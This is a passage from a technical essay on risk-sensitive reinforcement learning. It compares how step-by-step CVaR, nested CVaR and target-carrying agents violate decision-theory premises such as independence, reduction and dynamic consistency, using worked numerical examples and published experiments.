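A fully trained tabular Q-learner makes the same choice in cases 1 to 4, but this is weak evidence about whether violating independence harms an agent. The Q-learner could not have chosen differently, because the algorithm's form guarantees the relevant premises. Its table has no entry that distinguishes one closed branch from another, and its update averages over chance events whatever the rewards are.

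Which option the agent takes depends on the designer's choices. If the designer sets the reward to the square root of each prize, the agent takes the 3,000 in all four cases. Changing the reward or λ can change the agent's attitude to risk, within the limits of Theorem 2, but the agent would still choose the same option in all four cases.

A designer can loosen the first constraint by including the closed branch's prize in the state. The table then has separate entries for the gamble after a missed prize of 0 and after a missed prize of 50,000, so the agent can value them differently. With enough training, both entries converge to 3,200 because the same rewards follow in both cases. History-independence now comes from the objective, which is the expected return from here on, rather than from a state that can't record the missed prize. Before training is complete, the two entries may differ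 by chance, since each is updated only from its own visits. If they do, a tester who varied the closed branch's prize would see the agent respond to it. That response would fade with more training, whereas a response caused by the rewards themselves would remain.

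## Agents that apply a risk measure afresh at every step

A Q-learner that maximises the average return is indifferent between two actions with the same average, even if one occasionally ends in ruin. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of the return for each state and action, so the designer can rank actions by any summary of that distribution. A common way to make such an agent cautious is to rank actions at every step by the average of their worst outcomes, counting only the return from that step on.

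### Learning the distribution of returns

The Bellman equation has a counterpart for distributions:

Z(*s*, *a*) has the same distribution as *R* + γ · Z(*S*′, *A*′)

Z(*s*, *a*) is the random return from taking action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the immediate reward, and *S*′ and *A*′ are the next state and the agent's next action. In the two-stage example, if the agent is going to gamble, its return from the start is drawn from the gamble's distribution with probability 0.25 and is otherwise 0.

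The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so agents usually store an approximation, such as a fixed list of quantiles. The 0.1 quantile is the value that the worst tenth of returns do not exceed. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaces the list with a neural network that takes a state and a fraction between 0 and 1 and outputs that quantile of the return for each action. Averaging the outputs for fractions drawn evenly from the whole range estimates each action's mean return. The designer can make the agent cautious by having it draw fractions only from 0 to 0.1, so that it estimates the average of the worst tenth of returns instead.

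### CVaR and the two-stage example

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes (*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst outcome. If an outcome straddles the boundary of the worst fraction, only the part of its probability inside that fraction counts.

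Take the gamble at α = 0.9. The worst 90 per cent of its outcomes consist of the 0.2 chance of nothing and 0.7 of the 0.8 chance of 4,000. The CVaR is therefore 0.7 × 4,000 / 0.9, or 3,111. An equivalent definition, which also works for outcomes that straddle the boundary, is

CVaR(Z) = max over *t* of { *t* − E[max(*t* − Z, 0)] / α }

The best threshold *t* is the α quantile of Z, which is 4,000 for the gamble. The formula then gives 4,000 − (0.2 × 4,000) / 0.9 = 3,111, as before.

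| Where the agent evaluates the options | 3,000 | Gamble on 4,000 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the second stage | 3,000 | 3,111 | gamble |
| At the start | 500 | 444 | 3,000 |

At the start, the safe plan offers a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.75 chance of nothing. Its worst 90 per cent of outcomes combine the 0.75 chance of nothing with a 0.15 chance of 3,000, so its CVaR is 450 / 0.9 = 500. The risky plan offers a 0.20 chance of 4,000 and a 0.80 chance of nothing. Its worst 90 per cent include a 0.10 chance of 4,000, so its CVaR is 400 / 0.9, or about 444. The best plan at the start is therefore to take the 3,000, but an agent that applies CVaR afresh at the second stage chooses the gamble.

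Approximation error does not explain the mismatch. Marthe and colleagues bound the error in CVaR when an agent evaluates a fixed policy from stored quantiles. With 200 quantiles, the bound for this game is about 22, which is too small to reverse either comparison. The level of α matters more, because the reversal occurs only when α is between 0.8 and 0.95. Above that range the agent prefers the gamble at both points, and below it at neither point.

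### Why people tend to reverse the other way

The CVaR agent does the opposite of most people in Kahneman and Tversky's study, who preferred the 3,000 only when it was certain. Like the rank-dependent agent in the first section, it multiplies a prize by a weight *w*(*p*) that depends on the chance of winning, *p*, but it uses different weights. For α = 0.9, *w*(*p*) is (*p* − 0.1) / 0.9 when *p* exceeds 0.1, and 0 otherwise. A prize with a 10 per cent chance therefore gets no weight, whereas people tend to overweight small chances.

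The gamble is better when the weight on its prize is more than three quarters of the weight on the 3,000. At the second stage the weights are 0.78 and 1, so the gamble is better. At the start they are 0.11 and 0.17, a ratio of about two thirds, so the gamble is worse. Ignoring the best tenth of outcomes removes an eighth of the gamble's chance of winning at the second stage but half of it at the start.

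Dabney and colleagues also tried a weighting formula from prospect theory, with a parameter that other researchers had fitted to human choices. Their network applies the formula to the fractions it samples, which reduces the influence of extreme outcomes. In the two-stage example, the agent values the gamble at about 3,460 at the second stage. At the start, it values the safe plan at about 397 and the risky one at about 363. This agent also reverses its preference in the opposite direction to most people.

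Whether the agent is too bold or too cautious depends on the closed branch, here the 0.75 chance that the game ends at 0. The worst 90 per cent of outcomes at the start include that whole chance, which leaves room for 0.15 of the 0.25 chance of reaching the second stage. Seen from the start, the right level for judging the second stage is therefore 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.6. At that level the gamble is worth 2,667, which is less than the 3,000. The agent uses 0.9 instead, which makes it too bold.

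If the closed branch instead pays 50,000 and α is 0.5, every second-stage outcome falls within the worst half of outcomes. From the start, the agent should therefore judge the second stage by its mean, and the best plan is to gamble. On arrival, it values the gamble at only 2,400 and takes the 3,000. This reversal is in the same direction as the human pattern.

*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) gives a general formula for these shifting levels. In one of its examples, a level of 0.4 at the start corresponds to 0.5 in one of the two possible next states and 0.25 in the other. An agent that applies CVaR afresh would use 0.4 in both states.

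### Which premise fails

These agents satisfy history-independence, since they rank actions by the distribution of remaining reward, which neither the closed branch nor past reward affects. They also satisfy reduction, because the recursion multiplies probabilities through the tree before the agent calculates CVaR. The risky plan scores 444 whether its outcome depends on one draw or two. They violate dynamic consistency, since the agent would commit to the 3,000 at the start but gambles when it reaches the choice.

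In the basic game, such an agent behaves exactly like a naive chooser, but its training gives it more foresight. Dabney and colleagues use the same cautious rule to choose actions and to pick the next action *A*′ in the learning target. A fully trained agent's valuation therefore accounts for its later gamble, and it values the start at 444. A naive chooser would expect to take the 3,000 and so would value the start at 500.

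The cancellation fee from the first section distinguishes sophisticated choosers from naive ones. Suppose the agent holds the 3,000 option, can swap it for the gamble at the second stage, and can pay 40 at the start to cancel the swap. Cancelling is worth 500 − 40 = 460 and not cancelling is worth 444, so the trained agent pays. By this test it is a sophisticated chooser, and it is open to the kind of exploitation that Gustafsson describes. An agent is naive if its estimates at the start do not yet reflect its behaviour at the second stage.

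### What the agent optimises

Lim and Malik (2022) prove in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that an agent choosing by CVaR at every step can miss the best policy under both of the obvious measures of risk for the whole task, static CVaR and nested CVaR. Static CVaR scores the distribution of the final total once, from the start. Nested CVaR, which some researchers call dynamic, scores the last stage, treats that score as the outcome of the stage before, and so on back to the start.

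In their counterexample for the static measure, the game has a 0.5 probability of ending with a prize of 1. Otherwise the agent chooses between 0.01 for sure and an even chance of 1 or 0. At α = 0.3, the agent takes the 0.01 because the worst 30 per cent of the gamble's outcomes are all 0. Evaluated from the start, though, the plan to gamble ends in 0 only a quarter of the time and has a CVaR of 0.167, compared with 0.01 for the plan the agent follows. The agent could do better without memory by following a fixed rule of always gambling.

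In the counterexample for the nested measure, the agent chooses at the start between taking 0.01 and playing a game that pays 0 if the agent loses two even draws in a row and 1 otherwise. The step-by-step agent values the game at 0.167, based on the distribution of the total, and plays. The nested measure assigns 0 to the position after one loss, and therefore 0 to the whole game, so it ranks the 0.01 higher.

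Both failures are consistent with the theorem that, among continuous objectives, backward recursion can optimise only the mean and exponential utilities. The trained agent's policy does satisfy a weaker condition. At each node, its action has the best CVaR of what remains, given what the agent will do later. This condition applies to each choice separately and does not guarantee that the policy as a whole scores well.

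*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the loss is much larger. The agent chooses twice between a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, one gamble has a CVaR of −10, so the agent takes the certain loss at the second choice. Given that second choice, the total has a CVaR of −15 if the agent gambles first and −10 if it takes the certain loss first, so it takes the certain loss both times. If it gambled both times, it would lose both gambles 1 per cent of the time. The worst tenth of outcomes would be that 1 per cent at −20 and another 9 per cent at 90, for a CVaR of 79. The average return would be 178 instead of −10.

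Zhou and colleagues also show that the learned values may never settle. If paying costs 10 instead of 5, both options at the second choice have a CVaR of −10. Gambling at the first choice then scores 79 if the agent will gamble again, but −20 if it will pay. If the learner breaks the tie at random at each update, its estimate keeps jumping between 79 and −20. In a game of fixed length, a consistent tie-breaking rule would stop this, but the agent could still settle on the worse policy.

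### The size of the loss in experiments

Lim and Malik tested the rule on a task with three decisions. One action has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Independent risks partly cancel over several steps, so the first action is less risky as part of a sequence than on its own. By their estimates, the best fixed policy uses the first action throughout whenever α is above about 0.63, but the step-by-step agent switches to the second at the last decision when α is below about 0.83. Their alternative, which compares the reward collected so far with a threshold, had a better CVaR at every level they tested.

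They then trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices for ten large American companies, and tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The alternative again did better, most clearly at low α. Zhou and colleagues found similar overcaution in a small grid world, where the step-by-step agent settled on cells with a sure reward of 20 and avoided cells with a 75 per cent chance of 100. They also added random penalties to a task in which a car must climb a hill. The step-by-step agent rarely learned to finish when the penalties were large, but it did about as well as their own method when the penalties were small. The researchers designed the risks in these environments to expose the problem, so the results show that the loss can matter but not how often it does.

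Moghimi and Ku report more mixed results from a simulated market whose price tends to return to its average. At α = 0.5, the step-by-step agent had a CVaR of 0.14, about half the 0.27 and 0.28 of two agents that optimised the static measure. It still beat a risk-neutral agent, which scored −0.24. At α = 0.2, it did slightly better than the two static agents, with −0.17 against −0.21 and −0.27. Evidently, an agent trained on the static measure can fall short of the best possible score by more than an agent loses by using the step-by-step rule.

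In their other comparison, agents had to land a simulated spacecraft in wind. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the step-by-step agent scored lower there because its risk measure was fixed. At α = 0.5 its CVaR was −1.3, between the 4.1 and −6.3 of the two static agents, but its results had a standard deviation of 29 across training runs, so the data are too noisy to support this explanation.

### Caution as a route to a higher average

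These losses need not concern a designer who wants a high average return and uses CVaR only as a training tool. In the two-stage example, the inconsistency even raises the average return, because the agent abandons the safe plan for a gamble with a higher average.

Dabney and colleagues judged their agents this way, by average score on six Atari games. Two cautious rules, one of them CVaR at 0.1, clearly beat the risk-neutral version on *Asterix* and *Assault*, though CVaR at 0.1 scored somewhat lower on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. Dabney and colleagues suggest caution may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which in many games leads to more reward. If so, the benefit depends on the game and is no reason to think the agent manages risk well elsewhere.

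The case that risk-sensitive agents explore better is less direct. Dabney and colleagues expected risk-seeking agents to explore more, but these did significantly worse than the risk-neutral agent on three of the six games. Zhou and colleagues describe a method by Keramati and others that shifts probability from the worst returns to the best ones during learning, so that the agent needs less experience to find a cautious policy. In that method, the added optimism helps the agent explore, and the cautious rule only determines what the agent is trying to learn.

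*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) cites one study in which risk measures made simulated robots more robust to noise in their movements, and another in which a risk-sensitive agent did better on real robot grasping data than agents that did not learn distributions of returns. The agents in the grasping study differed both in risk sensitivity and in whether they learned distributions, and learning distributions can help even a risk-neutral agent. The risk-neutral version of Dabney and colleagues' agent reached a median of 218 per cent of the human baseline across 57 Atari games, against 79 per cent for an older agent that learned only mean returns.

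Lim and Malik trained agents on the game *Asterix* with CVaR at 0.25. The agent that applied CVaR afresh at every step had both a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. They measured discounted return from the start of the game, which gives early play more weight than the final score does, and they acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

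## Agents that evaluate risk one stage at a time

The agent in the previous section learns the whole distribution of its return and applies CVaR to it again at every decision, which can lead it to abandon its best plan. A designer can prevent this by having the agent maximise nested CVaR, which evaluates each stage using only the scores of the stages that follow, treated as sure amounts, rather than their full distributions. This agent keeps to its plan and ignores closed branches, but it violates reduction.

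### The recursion

Let ρ be a one-stage risk measure, such as CVaR, that assigns a score to a lottery. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, give the equation for the value of a state. They work with costs, but for rewards it reads

V(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + ρ[V(*s*′)] }

where *s*′ is the random next state. If ρ is the mean, this is the Bellman equation without discounting.

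The agent's plan matches its later choices because ρ is monotone, meaning that improving some outcomes and worsening none never lowers the score. The action that scores highest at a later node therefore also maximizes the score at the start, so the agent has no reason at the start to want a different choice later.

Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score, so past reward changes every option's score equally and the agent does not need to remember it. CVaR also scales in proportion to the outcomes, so discounting does not change the ranking of later options, whereas it can with exponential utilities.

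The literature on risk measures calls the underlying property time consistency. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) defines it as the requirement that if one prospect is less risky than another in every state at the next stage, it is also less risky now. Ruszczyński and Zhang rely on an earlier theorem that any time-consistent measure has the nested form if it is monotone, adds sure amounts in the way just described and gives a score of 0 to receiving nothing.

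A time-consistent agent can still take its history into account. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) points out that the one-stage measure may depend on the whole past. For example, a designer could make the agent more cautious after it has missed a large prize, and its choices would still match its plan. Researchers rule out this dependence on history by adding a Markov condition, which lets the measure depend only on the current state.

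### The two-stage example with nested CVaR

At α = 0.9, the agent values the second-stage gamble at 3,111, so it prefers the gamble to 3,000 for sure. From the start, the risky plan offers a 0.25 chance of 3,111 and a 0.75 chance of nothing. The worst 90 per cent of these outcomes include a 0.15 chance of 3,111, so the plan scores 0.15 × 3,111 / 0.9, or about 519. The safe plan scores 500. The agent plans to gamble, gambles when it reaches the second stage, and would commit itself to gambling if offered the chance. It would not pay to cancel a later swap of the 3,000 for the gamble, since cancelling would lower its score from 519 to 500 even without a fee.

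When a single draw determines the outcome, the agent scores the 0.20 chance of 4,000 at 444 and the 0.25 chance of 3,000 at 500, so it now prefers the chance of 3,000. Across the four cases from the first section, it gambles in cases 1, 2 and 3 and chooses the safer option in case 4, which violates independence.

The proof of independence fails for this agent only at its last step, from case 3 to case 4, which requires reduction. This agent would be a counterexample to an argument with only the other two premises.

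Other nested measures can violate reduction without showing it in this game. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose measures based on the average of the worst of *N* sampled outcomes. With *N* = 2, the gamble is worth 0.64 × 4,000 = 2,560, and the agent plays safe in all four cases. The violation appears if the closed branch pays 5,000 instead of 0. The safe plan is then worth 4,125 in either form, while the risky plan is worth 3,933 in two stages and 4,173 in one, so the agent plays safe in the two-stage game and takes the risk in the one-stage version.

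Even a nested agent can choose a plan that it would not carry out, if that plan ties with another for best. Suppose the game reaches the second stage with probability 0.05 instead of 0.25. The worst 90 per cent of outcomes at the start are now all 0, so both plans score 0. An agent that chose the safe plan would switch to the gamble on reaching the second stage. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) notes that an optimal policy can be time inconsistent when the risk measure is not strictly monotone, meaning that improving some outcomes may leave the score unchanged. Solving the recursion at every node avoids the problem, because it selects the best action even where that action does not affect the score at the start.

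### Keeping reduction as well

Shapiro and Li cite a result that limits the options for a designer who wants a cautious risk measure that is nested and also respects reduction. Among law-invariant coherent measures, only the mean and the worst case give the same score whether one applies them once to the final distribution or stage by stage. A measure is law invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the final outcome. Coherent measures, which include CVaR, scale with the amounts and never penalise diversification.

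If the measure need not be coherent, the designer can also use an entropic measure, which is equivalent to an exponential utility from the section on Q-learning. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that a time-consistent measure must be entropic if its score at the start depends only on the final distribution and it counts every possible loss as a risk. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) adds that an entropic measure is time consistent only if its degree of risk aversion stays constant. Kupper and Schachermayer assumed an infinite number of periods, but *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two are enough.

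Researchers on risk measures have thus made their own version of the argument for independence, using law invariance instead of reduction. Their conclusion is narrower than expected utility because they also assume that adding a sure amount raises the score by exactly that amount, which excludes utilities such as the square root. Marthe and colleagues reached the same family of objectives by asking which ones backward recursion can optimise.

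Beiglböck and colleagues replace law invariance with a weaker condition rather than conclude that every time-consistent agent should use an entropic measure. Under this condition, the score may depend on the distribution of the outcome and on how information about it arrives over time. Time-consistent measures that satisfy this condition and some technical ones are chains of one-stage measures, each of which depends only on the distribution of the next stage's values, and nested CVaR is one example.

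### Training a neural network on nested CVaR

In *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022) built an agent that uses neural networks to optimise nested CVaR. An agent can learn a mean by reducing its squared error on one observation after another, but no such error function exists for CVaR alone. Earlier methods therefore simulated many extra next steps from every state the agent visited. An error function does exist for estimating CVaR jointly with the quantile that marks off the worst outcomes. Coache and colleagues train one network to estimate the quantile and another to estimate the gap between the quantile and the CVaR, using only complete episodes. A third network chooses the actions.

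The first test of the method used a simulated asset whose price tends to return to its average. The agent could buy and sell a few times and paid a cost for each trade. It learned a policy similar to the older method's in about half the training time.

In a second task, the agent divided its money among three simulated assets twelve times over a year. The assets had expected growth rates of 3, 6 and 9 per cent and volatilities of 6, 12 and 18 per cent. The least cautious agents put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, and more cautious ones moved money towards the least volatile asset, which narrowed the spread of profits. When prices tended to return to an average level, however, more caution reduced the worst losses only after Coache and colleagues added a risk-free asset, because until then the agent had to keep all its money in risky assets.

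They also fitted a model to the daily prices of eight American stocks. Cautious agents favoured steadier stocks, such as Amazon and IBM, over American Airlines and the cruise company Carnival. These results suggest that a neural network can learn sensible behaviour from a nested objective. The experiments include no agent trained on static CVaR, so they do not show that the nested objective serves an investor better than a static one.

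In a small example, the nested agent does worse by the static measure, CVaR, which here is the average of the worst 10 per cent of costs. The best plan has a static CVaR of −0.7, a negative cost and therefore a gain. The nested agent follows a plan with a static CVaR of 0, because the better plan includes an action that the agent judges too risky when the time comes to take it.

### What happens over many stages

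Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compares the static and nested measures on a two-step process with no choices. At each step, transition A or transition B occurs with equal probability, and a cost follows at the end. With α = 0.5, static CVaR is the average cost of the worst half of runs. Those runs have costs of 4 and 2, so static CVaR is 3. Nested CVaR considers only the worse half of the transitions at each step, which is A both times, so it is 4.

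Transition A happens twice in only a quarter of runs. With ten such steps, the nested score would depend on a single path with a probability of 1 in 1,024, although α would still be 0.5. Rigter warns that nested measures can therefore be much more conservative than static ones and are harder to interpret. A designer can check a static CVaR by running the agent many times and averaging the worst results. No fixed fraction of runs corresponds to the nested score, so α is hard to choose in advance.

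Nested measures also don't account for risks that cancel out. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 20 on each of 100 independent fair coin tosses, so the total averages 1,000. At α = 0.9, nested CVaR values each toss at 8.89 and the whole series at 889. Static CVaR values the total at about 980, because good and bad tosses largely offset each other. The deduction from the average grows in proportion to the number of tosses under nested CVaR, but only with the square root of that number under static CVaR.

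The number of stages may also affect learning. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove an upper limit on how much an agent loses during training because it does not yet know the best policy. For risk measures based on samples of *N* outcomes, each added stage multiplies that limit by *N*. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the limit does little to rule out large losses on long tasks.

Adding stages can make the agent either less or more cautious. In the two-stage example, the risky plan scores higher in two stages than in one because the agent has to win both draws and CVaR at 0.9 only slightly lowers the high chance of winning the second. If the agent instead gets two equal draws and needs to win only one, with the same overall chance of 0.20, each draw has a winning chance of about 0.106. Most of that chance falls in the best tenth of outcomes, which CVaR ignores, so the score drops to 49. With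 three equal draws, each has a winning chance below 0.1 and the score is 0.

### Whether an agent ought to respect reduction

The scores 519, 444, 49 and 0 are all for the same 0.20 chance of 4,000. The differences look like mistakes to someone who cares only about the agent's final wealth. An agent that holds the one-draw version would pay 50 to have the prize settled in the two stages of our example, since 519 less 50 still exceeds 444. It would then be 50 poorer with the same chance of the prize. It would also pay up to 395 to have the results of two equal draws announced together, although it can do nothing with the first result. A programmer who split one chance event in a simulator into several for convenience could change which option the agent takes.

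The usual defence of reduction is that two prospects with the same outcomes and the same probabilities give an agent no basis for preferring one to the other. Beiglböck and colleagues accept a statistical form of this reasoning for one-stage problems, where the distribution is all that anyone could learn from observing the payoff. They reject it for problems with several stages because one payoff may become known early while another remains uncertain until the end.

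In 1978, the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory of agents that maximise an expectation at each date but may care whether they learn a lottery's result early or late. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, uses the theory to represent hope, which she treats as a wish to leave uncertainty unresolved for longer. Such an agent violates only reduction. It is dynamically consistent, and if it prefers one later lottery to another, it also prefers a compound lottery that contains the first to an otherwise identical one that contains the second.

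A defender of reduction can redescribe the outcomes, as Gustafsson does for the mother's coin toss, so that winning after a month of hope counts as a different outcome from winning at once. The philosopher John Broome has developed the most careful version of this strategy. Faria objects that hope does not belong to any single outcome, because it depends on everything that might still happen. She grants that redescription can always rescue the standard theory, so she argues about which model is better. She thinks a model that represents time explicitly is better when people live through the waiting, while the standard theory may be better for a simple choice made once.

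Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, reject reduction for a different reason. They argue that a chance of a good can be valuable in itself, and that a 50% chance may be worth more than half as much as the good. Someone with this attitude may prefer a coin toss, like the mother in Machina's example, and may also want to avoid learning the result early, because learning it ends the chances. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that such attitudes are permissible but not required.

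These replies make it doubtful that rationality requires everyone to reduce compound lotteries, but they do not justify every failure to do so. One simple Kreps–Porteus agent values each second-stage lottery by its expected amount and, at the first stage, averages the square roots of those values. The table gives the sure amount that each agent finds as good as a 0.20 chance of 4,000.

| How the chance is settled | Nested CVaR at 0.9 | Kreps–Porteus agent |
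|---|---|---|
| One draw at the start | 444 | 160 |
| One draw at the second stage | 444 | 800 |
| Two draws, both needed (0.25, then 0.8) | 519 | 200 |
| Two equal draws, one needed | 49 | 628 |

The Kreps–Porteus agent prefers to learn the outcome as late as possible, which fits Faria's account of hope. The nested agent doesn't care whether a draw comes early or late, only how the uncertainty is divided among stages. It also violates independence for lotteries settled by a single draw, whereas the Kreps–Porteus agent satisfies the axiom at each date. A defence based on hope therefore does not extend to nested CVaR.

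Finance offers a better defence. Coache and colleagues interpret the score at each stage as the charge one would accept then in place of the remaining costs. A firm that must hold reserves against its position after every stage has a reason to care how bad the interim news could be, even if the final distribution is the same. In the two-stage game, nobody has to hold reserves and all the money arrives at the end, so a designer who cares only about the final amount has no such reason to value the risky plan at 519 in one form and 444 in the other.

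## Agents that remember how much reward they have collected

Some designers care only about the worst final totals, not how the risk is spread over the stages, so they want the policy with the best static CVaR. An agent that applies CVaR anew at each step can miss that policy, and an agent that maximises nested CVaR has a different objective. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that an agent can find the best static policy by remembering one extra number, the reward it has collected so far measured against a target. This agent keeps to its plan and satisfies reduction, but it violates history-independence. It is a resolute chooser, and philosophers disagree about whether resolute choice is rational.

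### Setting a target

Bäuerle and Ott start from the formula that defines CVaR as a search for the best threshold, and treat the threshold as a target *b* for the final total Z. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write the highest CVaR that any plan can reach as

max over *b* of { *b* − (1/α) · min over plans of E[max(*b* − Z, 0)] }

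The term max(*b* − Z, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the total misses the target. For each possible target, the agent finds the plan with the smallest average shortfall. It then keeps the target with the highest score. These are the scores in the two-stage example at α = 0.9:

| Target | Safe plan | Risky plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 500 | 333 | safe |
| 3,750 | 417 | 417 | tie |
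| 4,000 | 389 | 444 | risky |

With a target of 3,000, the safe plan falls short by 3,000 three times out of four, so its average shortfall is 2,250 and its score is 3,000 − 2,250/0.9 = 500. With a target of 4,000, the risky plan does better, but it scores only 444, so the agent keeps the target of 3,000.

The best score dips between these two targets, so a search that moved in small steps from 4,000 would stop there. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a grid of targets instead, and prove that a fine enough grid gets as close as one likes to the best CVaR. The designer can set the grid's range from known limits on the total reward.

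The agent subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. At the second stage it has collected nothing, so it still needs 3,000. The sure option leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.2 × 3,000 = 600, so the agent takes the 3,000, as planned.

Once *b* is fixed, minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the expected value of min(Z, *b*), a utility function that rises with the total up to the target and is flat above it. On this scale the gamble is worth 2,400 and the sure option 3,000. Since the objective is now an average, the ordinary Bellman recursion works, provided the agent's state includes the amount it still needs to reach the target. Ni and Lai point out that the policy then needs no other information about the past, although it looks history-dependent to an observer who sees only the physical state.

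The agent in Ni and Lai's study receives no numerical rewards. It infers them from human comparisons of whole runs, and an adversary has falsified some of those comparisons, so the agent's record of the reward it has collected is only an estimate. An error that affects only the worst runs can count up to 1/α times as much as it would in an ordinary average, or ten times as much at α = 0.1.

### Past gains and closed branches in one number

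The amount an agent still needs depends on what it has collected and on the target it started with. An agent can respond to collected reward and still satisfy independence, as the square-root agent in the first section showed. Suppose the game can't end early, and the first stage instead gives a reward of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability before the usual choice. At α = 0.8 the best target is 4,000. If the agent received nothing, it gambles, because the average shortfall is 800 with the gamble and 1,000 with the sure option. If it received 1,000, it needs only 3,000 more and takes the sure option. This policy has a CVaR of 3,500. A policy that ignores the first reward has a CVaR of at most 3,375, even if it randomises.

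Ávila Pires and colleagues note that Lim and Malik's threshold method uses the running total only to choose actions. It still learns a single return distribution for each state and action, which mixes cases in which the agent will later need a lot of reward with cases in which it will need little.

The target, by contrast, depends on branches that are already closed. If the original game pays 50,000 when it ends at the first stage, then at α = 0.9 the best target is 50,000. Every second-stage outcome is below that, so the agent minimises its average shortfall by maximising its average reward, and it gambles. If the game instead pays 0 when it ends at the first stage, the agent takes the 3,000. It has the same holdings and options in both games but a different target.

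The next table compares three agents that use CVaR at 0.9 in the four cases from the first section.

| Agent | Choice alone (case 1) | Choice on arrival (case 2) | Binding choice at the start (case 3) | One-stage choice (case 4) | Premise it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies CVaR afresh at every step | gamble | gamble | safe | safe | dynamic consistency |
| Maximises nested CVaR | gamble | gamble | gamble | safe | reduction |
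| Carries a target | gamble | safe | safe | safe | history-independence |

All three agents gamble in case 1 and play safe in case 4, so all three violate independence. They switch at different points, and each violates the premise that links the cases immediately before and after its switch. The third agent gambles in case 1 because it sets a new target for each game, and the best target for the second-stage choice alone is 4,000. An agent whose designer fixed the target at 3,000 for every game would play safe in all four cases and satisfy independence.

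Unlike the step-by-step agent, the agent that carries a target also refuses to pay 40 to cancel a later swap of the 3,000 for the gamble. It already plans to decline the swap, so paying would only lower its score from 500 to 460.

### What a running total makes possible

Ávila Pires and colleagues ask which objectives an agent can optimise exactly by working backward when its state includes a running total of reward. This total, which they call the stock, is the reward collected minus the target, so an agent with a target of 3,000 starts at −3,000. With discounting, the agent divides the stock by γ at every step to keep it on the same scale as future rewards.

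An objective must meet two conditions, indifference to mixtures and indifference to discounting. The first requires that if one set of return distributions scores at least as high as another from every combination of state and stock, it also does so when the starting combination is random. This is close to the weak independence property in Marthe and colleagues' theorem. The second requires that multiplying all the outcomes of two distributions by γ doesn't change their ranking.

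Both conditions are necessary (Proposition 13). If an objective fails either one, then in some environment an agent can know the optimal return distributions, always take the action that looks best according to them, and still end up with a suboptimal policy, which more training would not fix.

Under Marthe and colleagues' translation condition, adding a sure amount to both options must not change their ranking. The agent no longer needs to meet this condition, because its state now records that amount. In a game of fixed length without discounting, it can therefore maximise any expected utility, including the expected square root of its total reward. CVaR is still excluded because it isn't indifferent to mixtures, as its reversal in the two-stage example shows. The method therefore runs the recursion on the average shortfall, which meets both conditions, and uses CVaR only to choose the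 target.

In games without a fixed end, Ávila Pires and colleagues also assume that the objective changes smoothly with the returns, and they show what can go wrong without this. Suppose an agent cares only about the probability that its total reward is above 0. In each round it can collect a reward of 1 and end the game, or wait. Waiting once doesn't lower this probability, since the agent can still collect in the next round. But if it always breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it never collects anything, even though each choice to wait is part of some optimal plan. The researchers leave open whether smoothness is strictly necessary.

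The stock also lets a designer specify tasks unrelated to caution. If each apple gives a reward of 1 and the objective is to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible, the same agent collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent on this principle and tested it in small gridworlds and on the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach various scores within a range, and the researchers chose the score by setting the initial stock. This shows that a network can learn to use its running total in a fairly complex game, although reaching a chosen score is a different task from limiting bad outcomes.

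The same method works when the objective is the average of the best outcomes. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest this objective for scientific discovery, where an exceptional result is valuable and failed attempts can be discarded.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply the construction to a larger family of risk measures, each of which has the form

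max over *b* of { *b* + E[*u*(Z − *b*)] }

for some utility function *u*. The family includes CVaR, the entropic measure, and a version of the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For the last of these, the best *b* is usually the plan's own average total, so an agent that dislikes variance carries its planned average as its target. Wang and colleagues also study the nested version, and give methods for learning either kind of policy from a fixed set of past data.

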